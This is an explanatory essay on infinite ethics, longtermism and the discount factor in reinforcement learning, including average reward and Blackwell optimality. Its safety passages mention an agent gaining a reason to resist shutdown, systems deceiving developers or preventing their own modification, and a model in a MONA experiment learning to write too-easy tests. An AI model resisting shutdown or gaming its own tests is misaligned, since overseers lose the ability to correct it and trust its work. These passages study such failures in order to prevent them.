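Swapping person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4 and so on turns A into B and B into A. If A were better than B, B would also have to be better than A, so a complete ranking must rank them equally. Swapping person 2 with person 3, person 4 with person 5 and so on exchanges B and C, so they must be equally good too. It follows that A and C are equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto, since strong Pareto implies that A is better than C. The catching-up criterion avoids this problem by violating permutation invariance, since it ranks A above B.

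Goodman and Lederman then ask how many pairs of worlds an incomplete ranking can compare. If people can have only two levels of welfare, Sum of Differences is the largest ranking that satisfies both conditions, meaning that it ranks one world at least as good as another whenever any such ranking does. The same holds when each world contains finitely many welfare levels, given one more condition. It requires that, if one world is at least as good as another, averaging each with the same third world, in the same proportions, must not reverse their order.

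Anyone who accepts these conditions must therefore leave (2, 6, 2, 6, ...) and (3, 4, 3, 4, ...) unranked, since each has only two levels. The extra condition is disputable because it rules out some forms of egalitarianism, and the theorem fails if a world can contain infinitely many different levels. But an impartial evaluator who wants to rank many more pairs has to say which condition she would give up.

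### Better for everyone, or better whatever happens

It seems that a risky option must be better than another if it gives every location a higher expected value, and also if it turns out better in every possible case. Wilkinson shows that these two principles can conflict in infinite worlds. In his example, a new energy source brings a large but finite benefit after an unknown delay, and its pollution harms people forever, by smaller and smaller amounts.

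An invented example illustrates the conflict. Suppose future people fall into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only one group will benefit, and group n has a 1/2ⁿ chance of being the one.

| Group | People | Chance of gaining 1 | Certain harm to each | Expected change for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ½ | ¼ | +¼ |
| 2 | 4 | ¼ | ⅛ | +⅛ |
| 3 | 8 | ⅛ | 1/16 | +1/16 |

The energy source raises everyone's expected value. But whichever group benefits will gain only a finite amount, while each of the infinitely many groups loses a total of ½ from the pollution. The outcome is therefore certain to be infinitely worse than doing nothing.

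Arntzenius's method favours the energy source because it finds each location's expected value first. Wilkinson's method rejects the energy source because it first finds the difference between the outcomes in each possible case and then averages these differences. Wilkinson argues that Arntzenius's approach breaks several key principles of decision theory. The Sum of Value-Probability Differences gives no answer here.

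The conflict doesn't depend on adding up welfare or on expected values. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe two games in a hotel with infinitely many guests. The guests are split into two teams, each made up of groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on. We toss a coin until it lands heads.

- One Team Wins: if the first heads is on toss n, everyone in group n of one randomly chosen team gets a cake.
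- Both Teams Can Win: if the first heads is on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets a cake. If it is on the first toss, nobody does.

Each guest has the same chance of a cake in both games. But One Team Wins always gives out more cakes: 2 instead of 0 if the first heads is on toss 1, 16 instead of 4 on toss 2, and 512 instead of 32 on toss 3. Hong and Russell generalise this conflict into a theorem that also covers many theories that favour equality, avoid risk or discount small probabilities. They find every consistent way to resolve the conflict "quite radical".

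### Any chance of an infinite gain

If an infinite gain is better than every finite one, a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh anything finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson think any extension in the spirit of their additive, risk-neutral theory should have this implication. Bostrom calls it the fanaticism problem. He considers a rule that first maximises the chance of infinite good minus the chance of infinite bad, and uses finite values only to break ties. The rule would permit us to destroy a million human species to raise that difference by one part in 10¹⁶.

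Carlsmith adds that even a single, barely conscious lizard that is slightly happy forever would have infinite value, so the rule would require sacrificing any finite utopia for the smallest chance of creating such a lizard.

One reply is that strange possibilities cancel out, because for every story in which an act leads to infinite good we can invent another in which it leads to infinite bad. But the probabilities would have to match exactly, since even a slight difference would settle the choice, and Bostrom thinks that our hunches and rough analogies are very unlikely to produce an exact match.

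A more promising reply is that the most likely way to achieve infinite good also involves ordinary decency. Suppose our descendants might one day be able to create infinitely many happy people. Ending hunger and avoiding genocide would probably improve their chances of surviving and using this power well. The rule's advice would then be fairly normal, though Bostrom finds it odd that the wrongness of genocide should depend on such speculation.

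A rule that ignored very small probabilities but still counted nuclear accidents would not exclude infinite worlds, since Bostrom considers an infinite universe more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor. Ignoring all infinite outcomes, whatever their probability, would distort ordinary decisions. A research council that did so would favour physicists studying a theory of a finite universe over a slightly stronger group studying a theory of an infinite one, because it had excluded the cases in which the stronger group was right.

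Carlsmith doesn't regard fanaticism as the worst problem, because some people are willing to accept its consequences. But even someone who cares only about infinite outcomes has to choose between them, as in the hard cases above.

### Can longtermism survive?

Tarsney and Wilkinson think the longtermist argument survives if our predictable effects are finite, and probably grows stronger if they are infinite but comparable. But most of our important options might turn out to be incomparable, which would threaten the argument. They think we would have good reason to reject their theory if its best extension had that result.

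Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four alternatives: discounting for time, giving up impartial value, counting only those who will exist whatever we choose, and ignoring small probabilities. All four weaken the case for longtermism, but they find each less plausible than an extended version of their own theory. They hope the right extension will leave few real choices unranked, but admit that nobody has found it yet. Wilkinson (2026) offers some encouragement in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, arguing that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution that several proposed extensions of expected value theory cannot evaluate, but that a strong enough extension can.

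Carlsmith is more pessimistic. He thinks infinite worlds end the hope that a simple utilitarianism could answer every moral question for anyone willing to accept its conclusions, because there is often no total to maximise. He probably likes the expanding-regions approach best, but it makes position in space and time matter, which longtermists usually argue it doesn't. He points out that this is different from caring less about people who are further away. He also expects that whatever principles we settle on for the smallest infinity would fail in worlds with larger ones, such as a world with one person for every real number.

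He does not conclude that we should abandon the far future. He argues that every moral theory has to deal with infinite worlds, and he guesses that the best response for now is to help civilisation become wise and technologically mature enough to understand them better.

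## What the discount factor does in an AI system's objective

A philosopher can leave some pairs of futures unranked and still have a useful theory, but the designer of a learning agent has to give it an objective before it can learn anything. The usual choice is a discounted sum of rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 may reflect a view about how much later rewards matter or an estimate of how long the task will last, or it may be a setting that makes learning easier.

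### Three uses of γ

When γ is part of the goal, it sets how the agent trades earlier rewards against later ones. The designer of an agent that manages savings might base γ on the interest rate, because money that arrives earlier can earn interest in the meantime. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that even a small increase in γ, from 0.990 to 0.991, makes a constant endless reward worth over 10% more.

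When γ describes the chance that a task continues, the agent may not care about delay at all. The arithmetic is the same as for a yearly risk of catastrophe. If the task ends with probability 1−γ after each step, the agent receives the reward rₜ with probability γᵗ, so its expected total, without any discounting, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + ...

This is exactly the discounted sum. We can model the end of the task as an absorbing state (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999, *Decision-Theoretic Planning*), which the system never leaves once it enters, and give that state a reward of zero.

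Discounting and random stopping match only in expected value. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted sum is always 20. If the task instead stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the undiscounted total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 19.5, and one task in twenty ends after a single step. A risk-averse designer would not treat the two as equivalent.

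Treating γ as the chance of continuing also differs from treating it as a fixed weight when the agent can influence the chance of stopping. If the agent earns one unit of reward per step, cutting that chance from 5% to 4% a step raises the expected total from 20 to 25, so the agent should give up as much as 5 units of reward to make the change. If γ is a fixed weight in a task that never ends, the agent has no such chance to reduce. This matters for safety when people may switch the agent off, because an agent that treats shutdown as a risk it can reduce has a reason to resist it.

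The remaining use of γ is to help the agent learn. Many learning methods estimate the value of each state, or situation the agent can be in. They repeatedly replace a state's estimate with the best available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of the next state. A full round of these updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so cutting that error to a tenth takes at most 45 rounds at γ = 0.95 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

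*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that, when the discount factor γ is below 1, exactly one set of values for the best policy is consistent with the update rule. This is no longer guaranteed at γ = 1, because in an endless task without discounting, adding 7 to every value in a consistent set gives another consistent set.

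A lower γ also reduces noise. If rewards are independent and have the same variance, the variance of their discounted sum is 1/(1−γ²) times that of one reward, or about 10 times at γ = 0.95 and 50 times at γ = 0.99.

A designer whose goal has γ = 0.99 may train an agent with γ = 0.95 and accept some mistakes. For example, an action that gives a reward of −1 now and 2 after 30 steps has a discounted value of 0.48 at γ = 0.99 and −0.57 at γ = 0.95. The agent would learn to avoid this action even though the designer wanted it and nobody decided that rewards 30 steps away were unimportant.

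### When a goal reduces to discounted reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between finite histories, including gambles between histories. A history is a record of what the agent observed and did.

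Four of their axioms come from ordinary expected utility theory. Completeness and transitivity mean the same for gambles as they did for streams. The other two are new:

- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (This concerns probabilities, while the continuity in Diamond's theorem concerned streams.)

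These axioms give every history a utility u, so we can define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let x be one step of experience, and put it in front of two histories A and B. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to shrink by a factor γ(x), which depends only on x and lies between 0 and 1:

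u(x, A) − u(x, B) = γ(x) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write r(x) for the utility of x alone. The equation becomes

u(x, A) = r(x) + γ(x)u(A)

Applying this to each step in turn gives a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of the steps before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. If γ(x) is the same for every x, the sum reduces to ordinary discounting.

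*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some reasonable goals cannot be expressed by any reward based only on the present state and action. In one example, an agent moves between two states and must take a different action in each, but either pairing of actions with states is acceptable. The right action in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in the other, which violates the fifth axiom. The designer can fix this by adding a record of the earlier action to the state.

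Completeness is harder to repair. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that make every pair of options comparable. The Sum of Differences principle leaves many infinite worlds unranked, so a designer could not express it with a reward.

### Which axiom an undiscounted goal breaks

Setting γ(x) to 1 at every step is consistent with all five axioms, because they concern only finite histories. For policies that run for ever, Bowling and colleagues rank one at least as high as another if its expected running total of rewards is at least as large at every step after some point. This is the catching-up criterion applied to expected rewards. It cannot rank two policies that take turns earning 1 a step, with each turn longer than the last. The goal is therefore complete only for finite histories.

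Pitis assigns utilities directly to endless policies, and in this setting an undiscounted goal violates an axiom he calls horizon continuity. The axiom applies to a plan in which an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of this plan must approach the utility of following the first policy forever.

For example, an agent may either wait or collect a single reward of 1 and finish. Without discounting, collecting after n steps is worth 1 for every n, so the utilities do not approach 0, the value of waiting forever. With γ = 0.95, collecting after n steps is worth 0.95ⁿ, which does approach 0 as n grows. Horizon continuity thus rules out the endless postponement that trapped the community with the growing store of grain.

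An undiscounted goal can also break the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If one policy earns 1 at every step forever, another earns 1 once and a third earns nothing, any nonzero chance of the first policy is better than the second, so no gamble between the first and third is equal in value to the second. Tasks that are certain to end cause neither problem, and Pitis shows that they satisfy all his axioms with γ = 1.

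His axioms do not require the same γ everywhere. He imagines an agent that walks along a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path, and can move down a level but never up. The designer values staying on the high path for ever at 50, the middle at 0 and the low at 100. Moving down takes one step per level and has these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| From the middle, go down at once | 80 |
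| From the middle, walk one more step first | 70 |
| From the top, go down both levels at once | 70 |
| From the top, walk one more step first | 60 |

With a constant γ of 0.9, the reward for each step has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Walking for ever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one, which reverses the designer's order. Every constant γ below 1 causes the same reversal. Setting γ to 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle one restores the designer's order. Pitis also allows γ to exceed 1 in some states, provided the agent still discounts in the long run.

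A constant γ can still produce the right behaviour from an agent that finds the best policy. Pitis proves that for any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function makes the designer's best policy optimal and gives it the right value. The reward for an action is the value of taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus γ times the expected value of the next state. At γ = 0, the immediate reward for each action equals its entire long-term value, so an agent that maximises only its next reward can act exactly as a far-sighted agent would.

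### Serving people with different discount factors

A household robot may serve two people who differ in patience. Suppose that Alice's discount factor is γ = 0.9 per step and Bob's is γ = 0.99, that every reward benefits them equally, and that the robot sums their valuations with equal weight.

| Delay in steps | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Bob's share | Joint γ for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
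| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 72% | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 87% | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 99.2% | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 99.99% | 0.990 |

Bob's share grows with delay because Alice's weights shrink faster, so the joint discount factor rises towards his. In Weitzman's argument, the average of several possible discount rates falls towards the lowest one in the same way.

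This makes the robot inconsistent. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 1.05 at step 11. Alice prefers the earlier reward and Bob the later one. Evaluated at step 0, waiting lowers Alice's discounted utility by 0.019 and raises Bob's by 0.036, so the robot plans to wait. If it starts again with equal weights at step 10, waiting lowers Alice's by 0.055 and raises Bob's by only 0.040, so it takes the earlier reward.

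The problem is general. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people differ at all in their discounting, every way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and makes nobody a dictator. They had already stated in an earlier abstract, in *Collective Time Preferences*, that this holds even if everyone gets the same utility from each moment's consumption, as Alice and Bob do. Voting doesn't help, because it leads to intransitive choices, as the published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), shows.

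Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to act as social planners for others. Three quarters of the planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up the other people's utilities, which produces this bias whenever those people's discount factors differ.

Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem doesn't rule out time consistency, because it assumes that the group applies the same preferences afresh at every date, an assumption they call time invariance. The robot could avoid this assumption by carrying its old weights forward. At step 10 it would still weight Alice at 0.349 and Bob at 0.904, and would wait as planned. Hutter's calendar weights, described at the start, keep a single agent consistent in the same way.

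Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a constant discount factor but weaken the unanimity requirement, so that the planner has to agree with people only when everyone in every generation prefers the same option. They show that a patient enough planner can then discount at a constant rate without ignoring anybody.

A simple case shows why she needs more patience than the people she serves. Suppose every generation has one member, who discounts the future at γ and ignores the past, and the planner wants to give period t a weight of Γᵗ. The people born before period t already contribute γ times the weight of the previous period, or γΓᵗ⁻¹. The person born in period t has to supply the rest:

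Γᵗ − γΓᵗ⁻¹ = Γᵗ⁻¹(Γ − γ)

This is positive only if Γ is greater than γ. If people in one generation differ in patience, then over a long horizon the planner's discount factor cannot be lower than that of the most patient person. A planner for generations of Alices and Bobs could not use a factor below Bob's 0.99, because the first Bob would eventually give distant periods more weight than the planner does. The planner might also overrule everyone alive today when later generations disagree with them.

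### Why a consistent compromise has to remember

Pitis (2023) reaches a similar impossibility for reinforcement learning in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. He assumes that each person and the agent satisfy the expected utility axioms and are time-consistent, and that the agent is indifferent whenever everyone it serves is. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's value must be a weighted sum of theirs, which for two people is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

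Each person discounts value from the next step onward by her own factor, so those later values have weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ in the agent's sum. But the agent has a single discount factor γ and the same weights at the next step, which gives w₁γ and w₂γ. Because the two people's later values can vary separately, w₁γ₁ must equal w₁γ and w₂γ₂ must equal w₂γ, so γ₁ = γ₂ = γ.

Pitis illustrates the failure with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

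| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The agent avoids this problem if it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After playing once, it weights play at 0.5 and work at 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent chooses to work. The reward for playing now depends on how long the agent has been running. In general, the reward depends on the agent's history, which Pitis summarises with one extra number per objective.

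This consistency puts Alice at a disadvantage. After 100 steps, her weight would be less than a ten-thousandth of Bob's, even for immediate rewards, although she still lives in the house. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift back towards their starting values, a method he calls historical discounting. He tests it on a version of the work example in which the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With old weights fading by 2% a step, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step, whereas with full commitment to the original weights it would never play again. Judged by the agent's original preferences, the schedule with fading weights is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200.

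How fast the old weights should fade is an ethical question, and so is whether Alice's impatience should count at all when the robot decides about her later welfare. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objective time preference that the robot should use for everyone.

### Discounting in language-model training

Developers usually train language models on episodes that end. The model receives a prompt, writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and receives a score when the response is complete. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT this way and applied no discount within the response. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had its model write several answers to each problem, scored each answer, and trained the model to make every token in the better answers more likely, without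 giving later tokens less credit.

Setting γ to 1 has practical advantages here. At γ = 0.99, a score that arrives after 1,000 tokens would have a weight of only 0.00004 at the first token, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. Discounting would also favour short answers over equally good long ones. The total stays finite without discounting because every episode ends.

Training on longer tasks, in which a model uses a computer over many steps, makes the episode longer but still finite. Everything inside the episode counts in full, but what happens afterward counts only if the score reflects it. Developers publish few details about how they train their newest models, so we can't be sure how widely they follow the published methods.

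### How far ahead a trained system looks

The discount factor γ used in training determines which behaviour the training strengthens. It doesn't become a setting inside the finished system, whose aims could cover a much shorter or much longer period than the training episodes.

Suppose a developer trains two systems on programming tasks that last an hour. One aims only at a high score on the present task. The other aims to have its code in use ten years from now, and does each task well because developers keep systems that score well. If both write the same code throughout training, they get the same scores, so training can't favour the first over the second. But they might behave very differently once they could affect the next ten years.

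Rewards may also reflect an action's long-term consequences even when γ is low. In Pitis's construction with γ = 0, each immediate reward already includes all of an action's later value. Similarly, a person rating a model's advice about pensions may consider how it would work out over forty years, even though the episode ends with the model's answer. Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing about long-term plans before any reinforcement learning begins.

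*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure models' time preferences by offering them hypothetical choices between money now and larger sums later. It found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o better than an exponential one. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight after t months is 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. With k = 0.1, an invented figure, the first month of delay lowers the weight by 9% and the sixty-first by only 1.4%. A system that acted on such weights would make plans and later abandon them.

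These answers are weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent. People often discount hyperbolically too, so a model may just be repeating patterns in its training text. Its preferences between sums of money are also a poor guide to how much weight it would give to somebody's welfare in 2100, or how far ahead it plans when it carries out a task.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some safety researchers want AI systems to have short horizons. A system whose objective counts only rewards in the next few minutes gains little from acquiring resources, deceiving its developers or preventing them from changing it, because most of the benefits would come later. It is also less likely to find long-term strategies that earn a high reward in ways its developers did not intend.

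Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In their method, the reward for each step depends only on that step, so later rewards never strengthen earlier actions. This amounts to setting γ to 0 between steps. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a reward for each action based on how helpful she expects it to be in the long run.

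In one experiment on MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, and its final reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Suppose that passing earns a reward of 1, and that a program passes proper tests 60% of the time and easy tests every time. Easy tests then raise the expected final reward by 0.4, and ordinary training credits this gain to the step in which the model wrote them. Under MONA, the reward for that step came from the overseer's opinion of the tests, and the model did not learn to make them too easy.

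The method depends on the overseer's judgement, and she may approve an action whose harm she doesn't foresee or reject a good one she doesn't understand. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Rewarding only short-term results gives a developer some reason to expect a system with short-term aims, but no guarantee, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training.

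A longtermist can object that such a system neglects most of what matters. For example, it might advise a government on a dam repair that costs 1 now and saves 0.01 a year for as long as the dam stands. If its overseer considers only the next 50 years, she values the savings at 0.5 and rejects the repair, although it would save twice its cost over 200 years. If governments and companies came to rely on millions of decisions like this, the losses to later generations could be very large.

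The objection is weaker if the alternative is a far-sighted system whose aims nobody can check. Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill count a catastrophe caused by AI among the main threats to the far future, and a mistake in a far-sighted system's aims could make such a catastrophe more likely. They could prefer short-sighted systems for now, without contradicting their longtermism, and leave long-term planning to people. The overseers would then have to decide how much a benefit in 200 years should count towards their approval today.

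## Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A designer who doesn't want to decide how much a benefit in 200 years should count today could drop the discount factor and weight every step equally. The agent's total reward may then be infinite, like the totals of undiscounted utility streams. But undiscounted choice has a well-developed theory for problems with finitely many states. In these problems, a best policy always exists, and an agent can often learn one.

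### Gain and bias

A Markov decision process consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. We assume finitely many states and actions. We consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, because some policy of this kind is optimal under each criterion below.

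A policy's average reward, which specialists also call its gain, g, is the long-run average of its expected rewards. The bias, h, is the total amount by which a policy's expected rewards exceed its gain before it settles into its long-run pattern:

h = (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + ...

If the running total of this sum keeps cycling, we take the total's long-run average. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) then has a bias of ¼ and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has a bias of −¼. The difference is ½, the same as in the discount limit.

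Suppose an agent can have 10 now and 1 at every later step, or nothing now and 1.1 at every later step.

| Choice | Gain | Bias | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 1 per step | 1 | 9 | 1/(1−γ) + 9 |
| 0, then 1.1 per step | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1/(1−γ) − 1.1 |

The second choice has the higher average reward. A discounting agent prefers it only if 0.1/(1−γ) is greater than 10.1, so its effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) must be longer than 101 steps, and γ must exceed 100/101, or about 0.990.

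In this example, the discounted value is exactly g/(1−γ) + h. More generally, *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) shows that if the gain is the same from every state, a policy's discounted value differs from g/(1−γ) by at most the gap between its highest and lowest bias. As γ approaches 1, any difference in gain therefore outweighs every difference in bias. If the first choice gave 10 million now instead of 10, the second would still have the higher gain, although it would take about 100 million steps to catch up.

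### The average-reward Bellman equation

An agent can find a best policy without comparing all policies one by one. If the best achievable gain is the same from every state, it can solve the average-reward Bellman equation:

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)]

- h(s) is the bias of state s, which measures how good it is to start there.
- r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
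- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, so the sum is the expected bias of the next state.
- g is the best average reward. It appears on the left because each step uses up time in which the agent could expect to earn g.

A machine starts out working. At each step, gentle use earns 5 and breaks it with probability ½, while hard use earns 10 and always breaks it. A broken machine costs 1 per step to store, forever. The machine eventually breaks under every policy, so the average reward g is always −1.

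Adding the same number to every bias leaves the equation true, so we can set the bias of the broken machine to 0. For the working machine, the equation becomes

−1 + h = max(5 + ½h, 10)

The solution is h = 12, which makes both sides 11. Gentle use gives 11 on the right and hard use only 10, so gentle use is better. Average reward alone could not have ranked the two policies, because they have the same gain. A discounting agent would choose gentle use only if γ exceeded 10/11. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives a two-state example with the same gain and the same threshold.

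### Optimal for every discount factor close to 1

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 at the next step, with nothing at any other time. Both choices have an average reward of zero. Their discounted values are 1 and 2γ, so the second is better for every γ above ½.

A policy has Blackwell optimality if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The second choice meets this condition and the first does not. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one such policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out a proof:

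1. Under a fixed policy, the discounted value of each state equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state.
2. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
3. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points.
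4. There are finitely many policies and states, so there is a last point below 1 at which any two policies change places.
5. A policy that is optimal for some γ beyond that point stays optimal all the way to 1.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the machine shows that the reverse is false.

Blackwell optimality is still slightly impatient. Suppose one option gives a reward of 2 now and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing now, 2 at the next step and nothing after that. Under finite anonymity they are equally good, but 2 is greater than 2γ for every γ below 1, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal. This impatience never outweighs a difference in gain or bias. It also prevents some endless postponement, because an agent that can collect a single reward of 1 at any time will collect it at once.

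Arthur Veinott's criteria from 1969 show where the impatience enters. When γ is close enough to 1, we can write a policy's discounted value as

g/(1−γ) + h + c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + ...

Veinott compares policies by g first, then by h if they tie, then by c₁, and so on. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) numbers these levels from −1. Level −1 is average-reward optimality, and level 0, which also compares h, is bias optimality. A policy optimal at every level is Blackwell-optimal.

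| Stream | g | h | c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, ...) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (2, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last two streams tie until level 1, where the stream with the earlier reward ranks higher. An evaluator who wants to count both rewards equally can stop at level 0, which gives the same order as the discount limit in these cases.

In a problem with n states, a policy that is optimal at level n−2 is already Blackwell-optimal. Gaubert and colleagues show that far fewer levels may be enough if the problem is deterministic and the rewards are modest integers. The number needed then grows roughly with the square root of n.

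### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. A designer who knew this threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by applying ordinary discounting methods with a discount factor between it and 1.

It isn't always enough for γ to reach the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. In one of their examples, the agent has three options:

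- Option A pays 1 now.
- Option B pays 6 at the next step and −8 at the one after.
- Option C pays 8/3 at the next step and −16/9 at the one after.

A is always worth 1. B is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is greater than 1 when γ is between ¼ and ½. A is optimal from ½ upwards, but C ties with it at γ = ¾, so the Blackwell discount factor is ¾. A designer who used exactly that value might get C, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best choice between two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises.

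The threshold can be very close to 1 when a policy's advantage is small. If the second choice in the first example gave a reward of 1.001 per step instead of 1.1, γ would have to exceed 10,000/10,001.

Rare successes can push the required discount factor even closer to 1. Suppose an agent can try to climb a ladder with ten rungs. Each attempt carries a penalty of 1, and at every rung the agent moves up with probability 1/10 and otherwise falls to the ground. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so it is worthwhile only if 1/(1−γ) is more than about 10¹⁰. An agent with γ = 0.999999999 would therefore never try, even though repeated attempts would almost certainly get it to the top eventually, after a total penalty of about 10 billion on average.

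The ladder is a case of a construction in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives a formula for a safe value of γ, which depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominator of the probabilities. The rewards must be whole numbers and the probabilities fractions, since otherwise differences between policies could be arbitrarily small.

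The ladder has 11 states, rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. For every problem of this size, the new formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy if 1−γ is below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 formula would have required 1−γ to be below about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷.

Even the new value is of little use to an agent that learns from experience. Allamigeon and colleagues note that some learning methods need a number of samples roughly proportional to the cube of 1/(1−γ), which here would be about 5 × 10⁴⁰. A designer who knows all the rewards and probabilities can instead use linear programming, whose running time grows only moderately as γ approaches 1.

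### When the discount factor drops out

Another connection between discounted value and average reward holds for every γ. Suppose that in the long run a policy spends a share d(s) of its time in each state s, wherever it starts.

1. Choose the starting state at random, with probability d(s) for each state.
2. After one step under the policy, the probability of being in each state is still d(s), because these are the long-run shares. The same is true after every later step.
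3. The expected reward is therefore g at every step.
4. The expected discounted value is g + γg + γ²g + ..., which equals g/(1−γ).

If v(s) is the discounted value of starting in state s, then

Σ d(s) v(s) = g/(1−γ)

We can check this with a policy that alternates between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 2. At γ = 0.9, the two states have discounted values of about 9.47 and 10.53. The policy spends half its time in each, so their average value is 10, which equals the gain of 1 divided by 1 − γ = 0.1.

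Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that if we score policies by their discounted value averaged over the states they visit in the long run, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward, whatever the discount factor γ is. The discount factor then affects only how the agent learns, not its objective.

Common learning methods, however, choose the action with the highest discounted value in the present state rather than maximising this average, so γ affects their choices. In an example from Naik and colleagues, one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 after a delay of five steps. If both routes then return to the start at the same time, the second has twice the average reward, but a discounting agent chooses it only if γ is above about 0.87.

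Naik and colleagues' main objection to discounting applies to problems with too many states to list in a table. In these problems, the agent has to use a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, which can't represent every policy. An optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value in every state, and there may be no such policy among those the agent can represent.

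Suppose a robot can't distinguish two rooms and has to turn the same way in both. Turning left has a discounted value of 5 in the first room and 1 in the second, while turning right has values of 2 and 4. Neither policy is better in both rooms. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so we can always rank them.

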